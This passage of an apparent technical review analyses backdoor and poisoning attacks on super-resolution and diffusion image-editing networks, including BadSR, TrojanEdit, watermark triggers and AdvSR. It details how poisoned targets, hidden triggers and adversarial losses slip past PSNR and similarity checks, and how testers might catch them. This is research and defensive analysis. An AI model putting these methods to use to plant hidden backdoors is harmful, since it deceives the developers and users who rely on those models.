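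Even with selection, BadSR needs about 200 times the poisoning rate of *Narcissus* to get above 80%. Other attacks on networks that output images also need less poisoning. *Nightshade* (2023) uses fewer than 100 poisoned pictures, which look identical to ordinary ones, to control what a text-to-image generator draws for a given prompt. It exploits the small number of training examples for any one concept. A super-resolution network has no separate concepts to target this way, since all its training pairs teach the same task.

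### Five networks and seven triggers

Guo, Wen and colleagues trained EDSR, RCAN, ESRGAN, SwinIR and LIIF on DIV2K, a standard set of sharp photographs, to enlarge pictures four times in each direction. They poisoned 10% of the pairs. Besides their own trigger they tried six earlier ones, all with the same altered targets. Each figure below is an average of 15 results, from five networks and three test sets:

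| Trigger | Attack success | Loss of PSNR on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| BadSR's own | 86.3% | 0.10 dB |
| White patch | 84.7% | 0.42 dB |
| Blended picture | 84.0% | 0.17 dB |
| Reflection | 79.2% | 1.06 dB |
| UAP from the I2I backdoor | 74.1% | 1.25 dB |
| Colour shift | 69.1% | 0.24 dB |
| Warp | 57.3% | 0.25 dB |

With BadSR's own trigger, attack success rates ranged from 80.9% to 90.1%, and PSNR on clean pictures fell by 0.05 to 0.19 dB. Noticing a loss that small would require a clean baseline model trained on the same data. SwinIR was the hardest network to attack, with an average success rate of 82%. In super-resolution, the I2I backdoor was least effective against SCUNet, which also uses Swin Transformer blocks.

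The attacker doesn't seem to need to know the victim's architecture. The attack did no better on ESRGAN, which contains the substitute network, than on EDSR or RCAN.

A plain white patch does nearly as well as the optimised trigger, which suggests that the attack's success depends mostly on the altered targets. The patch worked poorly in the I2I experiments, where it had to make the network change the whole of a larger picture. Here the inputs are only 32 × 32 pixels, so every pixel is close to the patch, and the network only has to add a faint pattern. The main advantage of the optimised trigger is that it is harder to see.

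In the BadSR experiments, the UAP is the worst trigger for preserving ordinary quality, which contradicts Jiang and colleagues' finding that it was the best. Jiang and colleagues computed the UAP on the victim's own network, which an attacker who only publishes data can't do. Guo, Wen and colleagues don't explain how they made theirs.

The clean results are also unusually regular. On DIV2K, four of the five networks lose 1.30 dB with the UAP and the other loses 1.29 dB, while all five lose 1.13 or 1.14 dB with the reflection. The networks have quite different designs, and even repeated training runs of one design usually vary by more than 0.01 dB. Guo, Wen and colleagues don't comment on this or report repeated runs. Until someone reproduces the experiments, the small differences between triggers deserve little weight.

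### How close "almost identical" is

Guo, Wen and colleagues describe the altered targets as "almost identical to the original images". They compare them with those of the I2I backdoor:

| | PSNR against the correct picture | Typical pixel error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2I backdoor | 5.25 dB | 139 grey levels | 0.10 |
| BadSR | 28.97 dB | 9 grey levels | 0.69 |

BadSR's targets are much better hidden, but the comparison is a weak test because nearly any target based on the correct picture would score better than an unrelated picture of a bug.

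An SSIM of 0.69 is far from identical. The second factor in the SSIM formula compares contrast, so a given change counts for more where the picture is smooth. Suppose the change looks like random grain with a typical size of 9 grey levels, and c2 has its usual value of about 58.5. A window of clear sky with no contrast of its own then scores

58.5 / (9² + 58.5) ≈ 0.42

while a window of foliage whose pixels vary by about 30 levels scores 0.96. An average of 0.69 is plausible for photographs that contain both. The change would be hard to see in leaves or gravel and easier to see in sky, plain walls and skin.

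On DIV2K, the five clean networks enlarge pictures from a sixteenth of the pixels, and their outputs have a PSNR of 28.7 to 30.1 dB and an SSIM of 0.82 to 0.86 against the correct pictures. By PSNR, BadSR's altered targets are about as far from the originals as these enlargements are, and by SSIM they are further away. The enlargements lack fine detail, while the altered targets have texture that shouldn't be there. Someone who sees only the altered version might take the texture for camera noise, but anyone who compared it with the original would probably notice the difference in smooth areas.

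So a quick look through thousands of thumbnails would expose BadRefSR but not BadSR's targets, though careful inspection at full size might well reveal them. Guo, Wen and colleagues did not ask anyone to look for altered targets. They also do not report LPIPS for the targets, although they use it to hide the trigger.

They also tried looser limits on the target, again with LIIF:

| Limit ε | Typical pixel error in the target | SSIM | Attack success |
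|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9 grey levels | 0.69 | 85.73% |
| 0.10 | 16 grey levels | 0.50 | 87.82% |
| 0.15 | 21 grey levels | 0.40 | 88.56% |
| 0.20 | 26 grey levels | 0.34 | 88.93% |

Making the limit four times as loose raises the success rate by only 3 points, so the attack may well work with a limit below 0.05. A lower limit would make the targets harder to spot, but the experiments did not test one.

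### What counts as a success

In most of these tables, an attack counts as a success if a ResNet-50 classifier detects the target image in the output. Guo, Wen and colleagues trained the classifier for this purpose, and it was right on 92.42% of its test images. They don't say which images they trained it on. If it was trained on the outputs of backdoored networks, it may only be detecting the faint pattern that those networks add, whether or not a person would see any of the target image in the output.

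The table of looser limits fits this reading. If success required a recognisable B, letting the target differ four times as much from the original should raise the success rate a great deal. But the rates in that table level off at around 89%, and at around 92% when the poisoning rate rises, which may be as high as a judge with this accuracy can go. The reported rate is also exactly 0.00% for all 15 tests without an attack. Either nearly all the judge's mistakes are missed targets, in which case the true success rates are somewhat higher, or nobody ran the judge on those pictures.

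Guo, Wen and colleagues concede that BadSR does not produce the complete target image. This follows from the method, because a network that learned its poisoned pairs perfectly would return the altered target yₚ, which is designed to look like the correct picture. They nevertheless say that their example outputs show distinct features of the target image. If people can see these features, either the trigger adds damage of its own or the altered targets show them too. A PSNR between the triggered outputs and the correct pictures would help to settle this, but they don't give one.

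The white patch and the blended picture reach about the same success rate as the optimised trigger, even though neither is designed to disrupt a super-resolution network. The judge is therefore probably responding to something that backdoor training introduced.

### Effects on classifiers and detectors

An output that contains only traces of B can still do harm if software reads it. Guo, Wen and colleagues passed enlarged pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to three ordinary classifiers. For ResNet-50 the results were:

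| Super-resolution network | Accuracy, clean network | Accuracy, backdoored network, no trigger | Attack success with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDSR | 91.23% | 89.44% | 78.64% |
| RCAN | 89.50% | 86.90% | 69.80% |
| ESRGAN | 88.62% | 84.55% | 71.27% |
| SwinIR | 90.03% | 87.92% | 73.61% |
| LIIF | 89.81% | 87.25% | 74.90% |

The attack's success rate was between 67% and 79% across the three classifiers. Any misclassification counts as a success, so this includes the 11 to 17% of ordinary pictures that the classifiers get wrong anyway. Subtracting those leaves 52 to 68 percentage points. The comparable figure for the I2I backdoor was 38 to 51 points, though on a different set of pictures with many more classes.

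The trigger may cause part of this effect even without a backdoor, because it is designed to make a super-resolution network fail. Guo, Wen and colleagues don't report the classifiers' results on marked pictures enlarged by a clean network. They used only their own trigger in these tests, so the white patch can't serve as a control.

Accuracy on unmarked pictures also drops more than one would expect from the PSNR losses. The backdoor lowers the classifiers' accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average, and by up to 4.3 points with ESRGAN. With ESRGAN and ResNet-50, the error rate rises by about a third, from 11.4% to 15.5%, although ESRGAN's PSNR falls by only 0.05 to 0.16 dB. An engineer who tested the super-resolution network together with the classifier would be more likely to notice a problem than one who measured only image quality.

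The attack succeeded 62% to 70% of the time with three versions of the detector YOLOv3, and mean average precision on ordinary pictures fell by 1.4 to 2.1 points. Any incorrect detection counts as a success, so these rates may include ordinary errors, and no ordinary failure rate is available to subtract. The attack mostly survives compression and reduced bit depth in the training inputs.

### Hidden targets and control over the output

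Guo, Wen and colleagues say they are the first to consider how poisoned targets look in attacks on super-resolution. Ding and colleagues had come close in 2019, when they placed false traffic lights where people were unlikely to look. The target in Jiang and colleagues' I2I backdoor aimed at classifiers is also much like BadSR's, although they had no dataset to hide. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* (2026), Duba-Sullivan, Young and Reid leave the high-resolution target correct and change only the class label in a second loss that depends on a classifier.

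| Attack | Target for an attacked input | Does the developer or user see the training pairs? | What the attack aims to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeRaindrop Net attack, 2019 | Correct picture with a false traffic light | Yes, if the attacker supplies data | A changed object in a normal scene |
| AS-FIBA | Heavily blurred copy of the input | No, if the attacker supplies the model | A blurred face |
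| I2I backdoor | Picture of a bug | No | The bug |
| I2I backdoor aimed at classifiers | Correct picture plus a faint pattern | No | A normal-looking picture that misleads software |
| BadRefSR | One fixed photograph | Yes | That photograph |
| BadSR | Correct picture plus a pattern of up to about 13 grey levels | Yes | A picture with traces of the target image |
| Duba-Sullivan and colleagues | Correct picture | No, if the attacker supplies the model | A normal-looking picture that misleads software |

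A network learns to reproduce its training targets, so if the attacker's image is hidden in the target, it will be hidden in the output too. BadRefSR used one fixed photograph as the target, and MASA-SR learned to reproduce it at over 30 dB. BadSR produces a slightly wrong picture that often causes errors in software that processes it, but the attacker can't choose what the picture shows or which error the software makes. The attack on image compressors, however, can make a labelling network label cars as road, because the attack's training includes a labelling network.

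A faint change also helps an attacker who only wants to disrupt a classifier, because the output too may pass for a normal enlargement, unlike the I2I backdoor's bug.

BadSR still depends on the developer using both the input and the target from each pair. The altered target doesn't contain the trigger, so if the developer makes the inputs by shrinking the targets, the network can't learn to respond to the trigger. It would only train on a dataset in which one target in ten has some added texture.

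## Triggers in the input image of diffusion editing models, 2024 to 2026

Many models that edit images from instructions are diffusion models, and since 2024 researchers have planted backdoors in them that respond to a mark in the photograph the user wants to edit. A developer can check a super-resolution network against the sharp picture it should have produced, but an instruction such as "make it snow" has no single correct result, and the model may produce a different picture each time.

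### From noise to an edited photograph

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture remains. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, explain how such a model learns. The developer mixes a training picture x₀ with noise ε,

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. The network receives the mixture and t, and learns to predict ε. An editing model also receives the user's photograph and instruction at every step, and x₀ is an example of the finished edit. For inpainting, which fills in a missing region, the model needs a mask as well, to show where the gap is.

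The loss for a restoration network compares a finished output with its training target, while a diffusion model's loss compares predicted noise with actual noise at one step, so ordinary diffusion training never runs a complete edit. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger to the input photograph and uses the backdoor target image B as x₀, the clean image to which training adds noise. The model then learns to denoise toward B when the trigger is present.

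Jiang and colleagues left diffusion attacks out of their I2I experiments, arguing that these attacks manipulate the diffusion process, which a denoiser or SR network doesn't have, so the methods "cannot be applied and compared". That is a good reason not to borrow the training methods. The attacks they cite also mostly put the trigger in the starting noise of models that generate pictures from noise alone. An editor, however, takes a picture as input and returns one, so the attacker has the same two goals as in an I2I backdoor, with an instruction added. Some triggers carry over too. *TrojanEdit* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which Jiang co-wrote, tried the warp, the reflection and the colour shift on editors.

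### A learned trigger for inpainting

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (Li, Ma and Cheng, 2024), which appeared a month before the I2I backdoor, attacks text-guided inpainting. The trigger is a faint pattern that covers only the unmasked part of the photograph, because the masked pixels are all exactly zero and any change to them would be easy to detect.

A small network draws a new pattern for each photograph. Li and colleagues alternate between training this network and training the diffusion model, keeping the other fixed each time. To train the small network, they run the diffusion model for five steps on a marked photograph and adjust the network so that the result comes closer to B, a picture of a hat. They train the diffusion model to fill gaps normally in unmarked photographs and to produce the hat from marked ones. They leave the text blank half the time so that the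 hat appears whatever the user asks for.

The attacker controls the training and publishes the model, as in the I2I attack. Adding the backdoor required five passes over about 10,000 photographs of 64 × 64 pixels, which took half an hour on one graphics card.

Li and colleagues judge ordinary results by LPIPS and by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID runs many outputs and many real pictures through a trained network, and compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the two sets of features:

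FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

On about 40,000 pictures, FID was 1.00 for the clean model and 1.01 for the backdoored one, and LPIPS was 0.064 for both (lower is better on both metrics). The scores may be this close partly because the task gives the model much of each photograph to start with.

They report no success rate. The mean squared difference between the triggered outputs and the hat was 0.00685, a typical error of about 11 grey levels if pixel values run from −1 to 1, or 21 if they run from 0 to 1. A model they trained with two targets, a hat and a shoe, had lower errors of 0.0014 and 0.0021, so chance in training probably affects these figures a good deal.

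Li and colleagues suggest that a model's owner could use the backdoor to prove ownership. They test this by giving photographs marked with the pattern to a backdoored model and to one without the backdoor, a control that the I2I experiments lacked. The average difference from the hat was 0.026 for the backdoored model and 0.452 for the other, so the pattern alone doesn't produce the hat.

The only evidence that people would miss the pattern is a limit on how much each pixel can change and some example pictures. The limit is 0.04, which is 5 or 10 grey levels on the same two scales. Li and colleagues give no PSNR or LPIPS for the marked photographs.

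### TrojanEdit: a white square and an exclamation mark

TrojanEdit, which first appeared in November 2024, attacks editors that follow written instructions, including InstructPix2Pix. The attacker alters 4% of the training examples and again publishes the finished model. The trigger combines a white 16 × 16 pixel square in the photograph with an exclamation mark in the instruction. The target is a pixel-art cat or a photograph of a girl.

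The revised version of the paper compares this trigger with earlier ones on four editing models. The table below gives the averages. A false activation is an unmarked input that produces the attacker's picture. The last column gives the similarity between unmarked photographs and their edits, measured with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text.

| Trigger | Location | Attack success | False activations | Similarity to the original |
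|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch from BadDiffusion | Photograph | 71.8% | 2.0% | 82.7 |
| Patch from TrojDiff | Photograph | 68.0% | 12.6% | 81.5 |
| Warp | Photograph | 65.5% | 2.0% | 83.4 |
| Reflection | Photograph | 57.3% | 14.1% | 80.7 |
| Colour shift | Photograph | 49.5% | 27.5% | 81.3 |
| BAGM | Instruction | 91.8% | 11.5% | 71.8 |
| VillanDiffusion | Instruction | 90.0% | 5.0% | 70.3 |
| TrojanEdit | Both | 97.8% | 0.3% | 81.3 |

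By these figures, a mark in the photograph alone often fails, while a mark in the text works well but makes ordinary edits less like the originals. Using both does well in every column. The rates for individual editors are all multiples of 0.5%, which would fit a test on 200 pictures. With a test of that size, an editor with no false activations could still have a true false-activation rate of up to about 1.5%.

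The effect on ordinary edits remains unclear because the table of similarity scores has no row for a clean editor. The measure is also flawed, since an editor that ignored the instruction and returned the photograph unchanged would get the highest score. In a second version of the attack, where the target is a black-and-white style, TrojanEdit's similarity scores and attack success rates on the four editors are both listed as 95, 98, 96 and 95, probably because of a copying error.

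Guo and colleagues want the backdoor to respond only when both marks are present. They found that training on examples with both marks made InstructPix2Pix rely on the exclamation mark, which then worked on its own 96.45% of the time. As a remedy, they compute one gradient from examples with only the text mark and another from examples with only the white square, and combine them as

ρ = ‖g_text‖ / ‖g_image‖

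new gradient = g_text / ρ + ρ · g_image

As printed, this formula swaps the lengths of the text and image gradients instead of balancing them, so the weaker one becomes the stronger by the same factor. Each gradient also trains the model to produce the cat from a single mark, yet the reported success rate is 0% for either mark alone and 98.83% for the two together. Either the experiments used a different procedure, or something in the results is wrong.

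If the combination works as reported, it prevents accidental activation, but it doesn't hide the trigger. Anyone who looks at the photograph can see a white square, and Guo and colleagues don't measure how visible it is.

### Watermarks as triggers

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, hid the trigger with existing watermarking networks. Such a network changes a photograph slightly so that a second network can later read a message from it. They used three watermarking networks in turn to hide a fixed 100-bit message in photographs, and trained InstructPix2Pix to return one set picture whenever the watermark was present. They used 10,000 training examples, with a poisoning rate of 10%, and 1,000 test examples.

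The usual noise-prediction loss wasn't enough. With StegaStamp, one of the three watermarks, it gave a success rate of only 62.4%. Chen and colleagues therefore added a pixel loss. At each training step, they use the predicted noise ε′ to estimate the finished picture in one go,

estimate = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε′) / √aₜ

and compare it with the picture the model should produce. This makes the training more like that of a restoration network, and it raised StegaStamp's success rate to 95.6%. The weak results for image triggers in TrojanEdit may thus partly reflect how the editors were trained.

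In the following results, an attack counts as successful if the mean squared difference between the output and the target is below 0.1. This threshold is loose, but with StegaStamp no edit of an unmarked photograph met it.

| Watermark | PSNR of the marked photograph | LPIPS | Attack success | False activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 37.9 dB | 0.003 | 55.2% | 11.4% |
| StegaStamp | 31.9 dB | 0.055 | 95.6% | 0.0% |
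| RoSteALS | 28.4 dB | 0.031 | 89.4% | 0.3% |

VINE changes a typical pixel by about 3 grey levels, StegaStamp by 7 and RoSteALS by 10. VINE, the faintest of the three watermarks, is the least effective trigger. Chen and colleagues attribute this to InstructPix2Pix's encoder, which compresses the photograph before editing. The editor works only with the compressed version, which StegaStamp changes the most. Three watermarks are too few to confirm this explanation, but a change that the encoder discards can't act as a trigger.

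Chen and colleagues also write that Li and colleagues' triggers remain perceptible to people, but they give no measurement. Li and colleagues' cap of 0.04 guarantees a PSNR of at least 28 dB, or 34 dB on the wider pixel scale, so by that measure their triggers are about as faint as RoSteALS or fainter. Neither paper reports a test with human viewers.

Some common edits to a photograph weaken the watermarks much more than others. StegaStamp's success rate was still 85.1% after JPEG compression and 81.6% after added noise, but it fell to 20.1% after blurring, 19.7% after cropping and resizing, and 1.9% after rotation. The frequency triggers for image compressors were less robust to JPEG. With StegaStamp, however, JPEG compression also caused false activations. The attacker's picture appeared for 8.3% of unmarked photographs, up from 0% without compression.

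### BadRSSD, 2026

*BadRSSD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also puts a patch in the corner of an input picture, but its diffusion model isn't an editor. The model learns features that a classifier can use by rebuilding pictures from noisy versions, and it is tested on classification and image generation.

The reported success rates of 87% to 95% also depend on more than the patch. According to the *BadRSSD* supplement, marked inputs go through an extra alignment step when the model is in use. If z is a compact code for the marked picture and z_B the code for the target, this step computes

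z + (z_B − z) = z_B

and so replaces the input with the target before the model starts to remove noise. The results therefore give little indication of what would happen if someone simply submitted a marked picture to an image-to-image model.

### Testing without a correct answer

The training data for InstructPix2Pix contains an edited picture for each instruction, and a tester could compute PSNR against it. The score would mean little, because a good edit may differ from that picture, for example by putting added snow in different places. Inpainting is a partial exception, since a tester can blank out part of a known photograph and compare the result with the original, although a different fill may look just as believable.

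Chen and colleagues instead use three scores based on CLIP. One measures whether the change in the picture matches the change in the text, another how much the edit resembles the original photograph, and the third how well it fits a caption of the intended result. These are the averages for unmarked photographs:

| Model | Change matches text | Similarity to the original | Fit to caption |
|---|---|---|---|
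| Released InstructPix2Pix | 0.207 | 0.822 | 0.270 |
| Backdoored with StegaStamp | 0.208 | 0.759 | 0.255 |
| Backdoored with RoSteALS | 0.211 | 0.745 | 0.252 |
| Backdoored with VINE | 0.194 | 0.685 | 0.217 |

Chen and colleagues call the StegaStamp and RoSteALS models comparable to the released model. The first score supports this, but similarity to the original falls by 0.063 with StegaStamp. When they trained with the pixel loss alone, similarity fell by a further 0.075, and they called the drops in the three scores substantial.

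The cause of the first drop is unknown. The backdoored models had 50 extra passes of training, while the clean baseline is the model as released. Extra training might make edits less faithful to the original even without a trigger. A control model with the same extra training would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

FID has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues also attacked a model that generates small images from noise alone, and its FID improved from 12.80 to 11.76 with the backdoor. Since FID can improve by about a point after a backdoor is added, a tester can't infer much when it worsens by the same amount.

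Slight damage to ordinary results is therefore probably easier to hide in an editor than in a restoration network, where someone with a clean baseline can measure a loss of a few tenths of a decibel. This is an inference from the scores, as none of these papers tested whether people could tell clean editors from backdoored ones.

False activations are easier to catch because a tester can notice an unrelated picture without knowing what the correct output should be. At VINE's rate of 11.4%, someone who edited 30 ordinary photographs would have a 97% chance of seeing the attacker's picture at least once. With StegaStamp and compressed photographs, the chance would be about 93%. A successful attack is just as easy to notice, because the user sees a hat or a cat instead of the edit they asked for.

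The black-and-white version of TrojanEdit succeeded on 96% of marked inputs on average, and its output might pass for an ordinary editing error. A user who asked for snow and got a snowy scene without colour could easily conclude that the editor had applied the instruction wrongly. Guo and colleagues didn't test how users react, but because an edit has no single correct result, a black-and-white output should be harder to recognise as an attack than a fixed picture.

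## Super-resolution models that mislead without a trigger: AdvSR, 2026

A triggered backdoor is useful only to an attacker who can get the trigger into the pictures the victim processes. AdvSR, which Duba-Sullivan and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory posted in February 2026, removes that requirement. The attacker publishes a super-resolution network that enlarges pictures more or less normally, but causes a classifier applied to the results to label warplanes as tractor trailers. The network responds to the subject of the picture rather than an added trigger, so any photograph of a warplane is enough.

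Earlier work partly anticipated AdvSR, which Duba-Sullivan and colleagues call a previously unexplored way to attack an imaging system. The first version of the 2019 rain remover also had no trigger and changed any red traffic light it was given, but its changes were meant to be visible, while AdvSR leaves the warplane looking like a warplane. Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Pasadena*, came closer to AdvSR with a denoiser that cleans up a photograph and misleads a classifier at the same time. It computes each output pixel by mixing the neighbouring input pixels. A trained network supplies the mixing coefficients for most of the picture, and in selected regions the attacker substitutes coefficients that push the classifier towards a wrong answer. In one example, a classifier recognised a moped in a noisy night-time photograph and was slightly more confident after ordinary denoising,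 but it called the *Pasadena* version a comic book. *Pasadena* has to work out new coefficients for every photograph, so the attacker must be running the denoiser, whereas AdvSR stores the behaviour in the network's weights and doesn't need the attacker to be involved when the network is used.

### Three attempts that failed

The method reverses the aim of an existing technique. In *Task-Driven Super Resolution*, Haris, Shakhnarovich and Ukita (2018) connected an SR network to an already trained object detector and trained the SR network to improve detection, without changing the detector. This works with any differentiable detector, meaning one where it is possible to calculate how a small change in a pixel would alter the output. An attacker can use the same setup to make the output less accurate.

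Making them worse for just one class was difficult. In *Deploying Adversarial Attacks in Super-Resolution Models*, a technical report from the same laboratory, Reid, Duba-Sullivan and colleagues (2025) describe three attempts that failed before one worked. They used the SR network SwinIR and a classifier from the YOLOv11 family, which they had trained to distinguish 40 kinds of vehicle plus sharks, strawberries and triceratopses.

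They first altered the training targets. For each sharp picture, they computed a faint pattern that made the classifier misread it, added the pattern to the target and trained SwinIR on the result. SwinIR didn't learn to mislead the classifier. Each pattern depended on its picture and the picture's class, but SwinIR's loss included no information about classes. Patterns that differ from picture to picture probably also cancel out, because a pixel loss favours a blend of the plausible outputs.

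A universal adversarial perturbation avoids this problem because it is the same for every picture. SwinIR did learn to add one, but added it to every picture, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 62% across all classes. The I2I backdoor aimed at classifiers avoids this loss by adding its pattern only when the trigger is present.

For the third attempt, Reid and colleagues left the targets alone and changed the loss to

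p_warplane( F(x) ) + λ · | F(x) − y |

where F(x) is the enlarged picture, y is the correct one, and p_warplane is the probability that the classifier assigns to "warplane". Training stopped the classifier from ever answering "warplane", but it also ruined the classifier's accuracy on the other classes. The formula explains why, since it penalises one answer and does nothing to keep the others correct.

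### The joint loss

AdvSR's loss has a term for every class. In the notation used so far, it is

−log p_c( F(x) ) + λ · [ | F(x) − y | + 0.01 · (perceptual difference between F(x) and y) ]

where c is the true class of the picture, unless the picture shows a warplane, in which case c is "tractor trailer". The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier. It is zero when the classifier is certain of c, 0.7 when it gives c a probability of one half, and 4.6 when it gives c one chance in a hundred. Here the classifier's weights stay fixed and only F's weights change, so F learns to draw ordinary vehicles in a way that keeps the classifier right, and warplanes in a way that makes it answer "tractor trailer". The bracket is an ordinary SR loss with the correct picture as its target.

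The number λ sets how much picture quality counts against misleading the classifier. The two parts of the loss are on different scales, so Duba-Sullivan and colleagues choose a ratio r instead and compute

λ = r · (first term before training) / (bracket before training)

For example, if the first term starts at 1.5 and the bracket at 0.05, r = 1 gives λ = 30, so the two parts start with equal weight. A smaller r gives the attack more weight. They tried several values and settled on 0.5 for SRCNN, an early and very small SR network, and 0.05 for the larger EDSR and SwinIR. They attribute this difference to the larger networks' capacity to keep pictures sharp even when the loss puts less weight on sharpness.

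### Five classes

Duba-Sullivan and colleagues made the inputs by slightly blurring ImageNet pictures and halving their width and height. They trained a clean baseline for each network, starting from the same published weights and using only the super-resolution part of the loss. This is a better control than most of the backdoor experiments had, because any difference in the results comes from the attack or from chance, not from extra training.

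In the first experiment the classifier chose between five classes, with 50 test pictures in each:

| Network | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Warplanes read as tractor trailers | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN, clean | 26.59 dB | 0.85 | 0.15 | 4% | 98.5% |
| SRCNN, AdvSR | 25.99 dB | 0.81 | 0.26 | 82% | 97.0% |
| EDSR, clean | 27.50 dB | 0.85 | 0.13 | 4% | 98.0% |
| EDSR, AdvSR | 26.31 dB | 0.82 | 0.21 | 68% | 97.5% |
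| SwinIR, clean | 27.34 dB | 0.85 | 0.12 | 4% | 98.0% |
| SwinIR, AdvSR | 27.59 dB | 0.85 | 0.14 | 80% | 98.0% |

The SwinIR result is striking because the classifier mistakes four in five warplanes for tractor trailers, yet PSNR and SSIM give a tester no reason to suspect the model. Its PSNR is slightly higher than the baseline's, presumably by chance, and its LPIPS is slightly worse. The classifier makes no more mistakes than before on the other classes.

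The attack reduces the other two networks' image quality somewhat. SRCNN loses 0.6 dB and EDSR 1.2 dB, and their LPIPS rises by more than half. In the example pictures, the attacked networks leave faint artefacts along edges and in plain backgrounds.

Each success rate was measured on only 50 photographs of warplanes. SwinIR's 80% is 40 of those photographs, and its true rate on similar ones could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. SRCNN's rate is higher by just one photograph. The main result holds despite this uncertainty, because the clean networks caused only two such errors each.

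The classifier labeled all the misclassified warplanes as tractor trailers. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues take this as a sign of precision, but the test is easy because a classifier with five classes has only four possible wrong labels.

### Twenty classes

The second experiment used 19 kinds of vehicle and strawberries, and the attack did much worse:

| Network | PSNR | SSIM | Warplanes read as tractor trailers | Warplanes misread in any way | Accuracy on other classes |
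|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN, clean | 26.12 dB | 0.84 | 0% | 12% | 89.9% |
| SRCNN, AdvSR | 23.44 dB | 0.74 | 24% | 40% | 84.7% |
| EDSR, clean | 26.85 dB | 0.85 | 0% | 10% | 90.1% |
| EDSR, AdvSR | 20.33 dB | 0.51 | 14% | 34% | 87.8% |
| SwinIR, clean | 26.05 dB | 0.84 | 0% | 10% | 90.3% |
| SwinIR, AdvSR | 20.57 dB | 0.48 | 26% | 60% | 85.4% |

The networks lose between 2.7 and 6.5 dB. For SwinIR, the typical pixel error rises from 13 to 24 grey levels, and the pictures show artefacts and false colours. The scene is still recognisable, but nobody who saw the output would choose this model for enlarging pictures. The attacker also loses control over the wrong label, because the classifier labels more than half of the warplanes that SwinIR hides as something other than a tractor trailer. An attacker who only wants warplanes to go unrecognised might still be satisfied, because the classifier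 now misses 60% of them instead of 10%.

Duba-Sullivan and colleagues suggest that the larger classifier may be more robust, or that the two parts of the loss are harder to balance when warplanes make up a smaller share of the data. Their choice of r may also have contributed. They divided r by four to keep a similar balance, because warplanes are 20% of the training pictures in the first experiment and 5% in the second. But the formula for λ already adjusts for some of this difference. Before training, most of the first term comes from warplanes that carry the wrong label, so with fewer warplanes both the term and λ start lower. Dividing r by four as well may have reduced the weight on picture quality by much more than a factor of four. The researchers report tuning r only for the five-class experiment. A larger r would probably have made the pictures look better, though fewer warplanes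 might have been misread.

For the same reason, it is too early to say which architecture is most vulnerable. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues call SwinIR the easiest to attack and suspect that its richer internal features help it encode the attack. That fits the five-class results. With twenty classes, SwinIR hides the most warplanes but also has the lowest SSIM of the three architectures, and SRCNN reaches nearly the same targeted rate with half the PSNR loss.

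The 43-class experiment of 2025 shows the trade-off within a single training run. After five passes over the data, the classifier recognised 10% of the warplanes in SwinIR's output, compared with 82% in the sharp originals, but the planes had obvious colour distortion. After 30 passes, the distortion was visible only on close inspection, and the classifier recognised 36%. It labelled 36% of the warplanes as tractor trailers after five passes and 28% after 30. If the descriptions of the example pictures are a fair guide, the 30-pass model's attack on 43 classes was less noticeable than the 2026 models' attacks on 20. A proper comparison would need its PSNR on the test pictures, which Reid and colleagues don't give.

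### What the attacker has to know

Duba-Sullivan and colleagues consider their attacker more realistic than one who needs to add triggers to a victim's pictures. An attacker could place an altered model in a public repository, or alter one while fine-tuning it for a client, without seeing what it is used for. But the attacker needs a copy of the classifier to train AdvSR, because the loss passes every enlarged picture through it. A triggered attack may not need one. Every experiment also tested AdvSR on the classifier it was trained with.

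Nobody has shown that the attack works on a classifier the attacker has never seen. AdvSR may transfer to unfamiliar classifiers less well than the I2I backdoor did, because it has to make warplanes register as tractor trailers while keeping every other class correct, and the boundary between those two classes may differ between classifiers. The 2024 attack on image compressors, which also aimed at one chosen wrong answer, transferred only partly.

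An attacker might manage anyway, because many users adapt public models by retraining only the last layer. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues made their classifiers this way from the public YOLOv11 weights. Two classifiers made like this from the same public model share all their other layers, so an attacker who guessed which model a victim had started from would know most of the victim's classifier. Researchers could learn a good deal about how practical the attack is from a simple experiment that trains it against one such classifier and tests it on another.

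The evidence is narrow in other ways too. All the results concern warplanes and tractor trailers, which look nothing alike. Two similar classes might be easier to confuse, although the error would be less remarkable. The low-resolution inputs all come from the same simulated blur, so it is unknown whether the attack works on pictures from a real low-resolution camera. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues also didn't test whether the attack survives fine-tuning the SR network on clean pictures. Users often do this to adapt a downloaded model, and the classifier plays no part in it, so nothing in that training would help to preserve the attack. The paper, published in the *Electronic Imaging* proceedings in March 2026, fairly describes AdvSR as a proof of concept.

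### Testing the picture and testing the pipeline

An engineer who combines an SR network with a classifier may well test them separately, measuring the SR network's PSNR on upscaled images and the classifier's accuracy on sharp photographs. The attacked SwinIR from the five-class experiment would pass the first test, and the classifier, which has not been tampered with, would pass the second. The fault appears only when the classifier processes the SR network's output.

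To find the attack, the engineer needs ordinary labelled pictures and a count of errors for each class. The classifier recognised 96% of warplanes when the clean SwinIR processed the images first, and 20% when the attacked version did. At these rates, five photographs of warplanes would nearly always be enough to detect the attack. A clean pipeline would get at least four of them right more than 98% of the time, and the attacked pipeline would do so less than 1% of the time.

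With only five classes, overall accuracy would also reveal the attack, since it falls from 97.6% to 82.4% across all 250 test pictures. But the more classes there are, the less one of them affects the average. In the 43-class experiment, the classifier's accuracy was 87.3% on the sharp originals and 84.6% on the enlargements that hid the most warplanes. The warplanes account for 1.7 points of that 2.7-point drop. An engineer could easily attribute the whole drop to the enlargement, since an SR network never restores all the detail. With a thousand equally common classes, an attack that hid one of them completely would lower overall accuracy by a tenth of a point.

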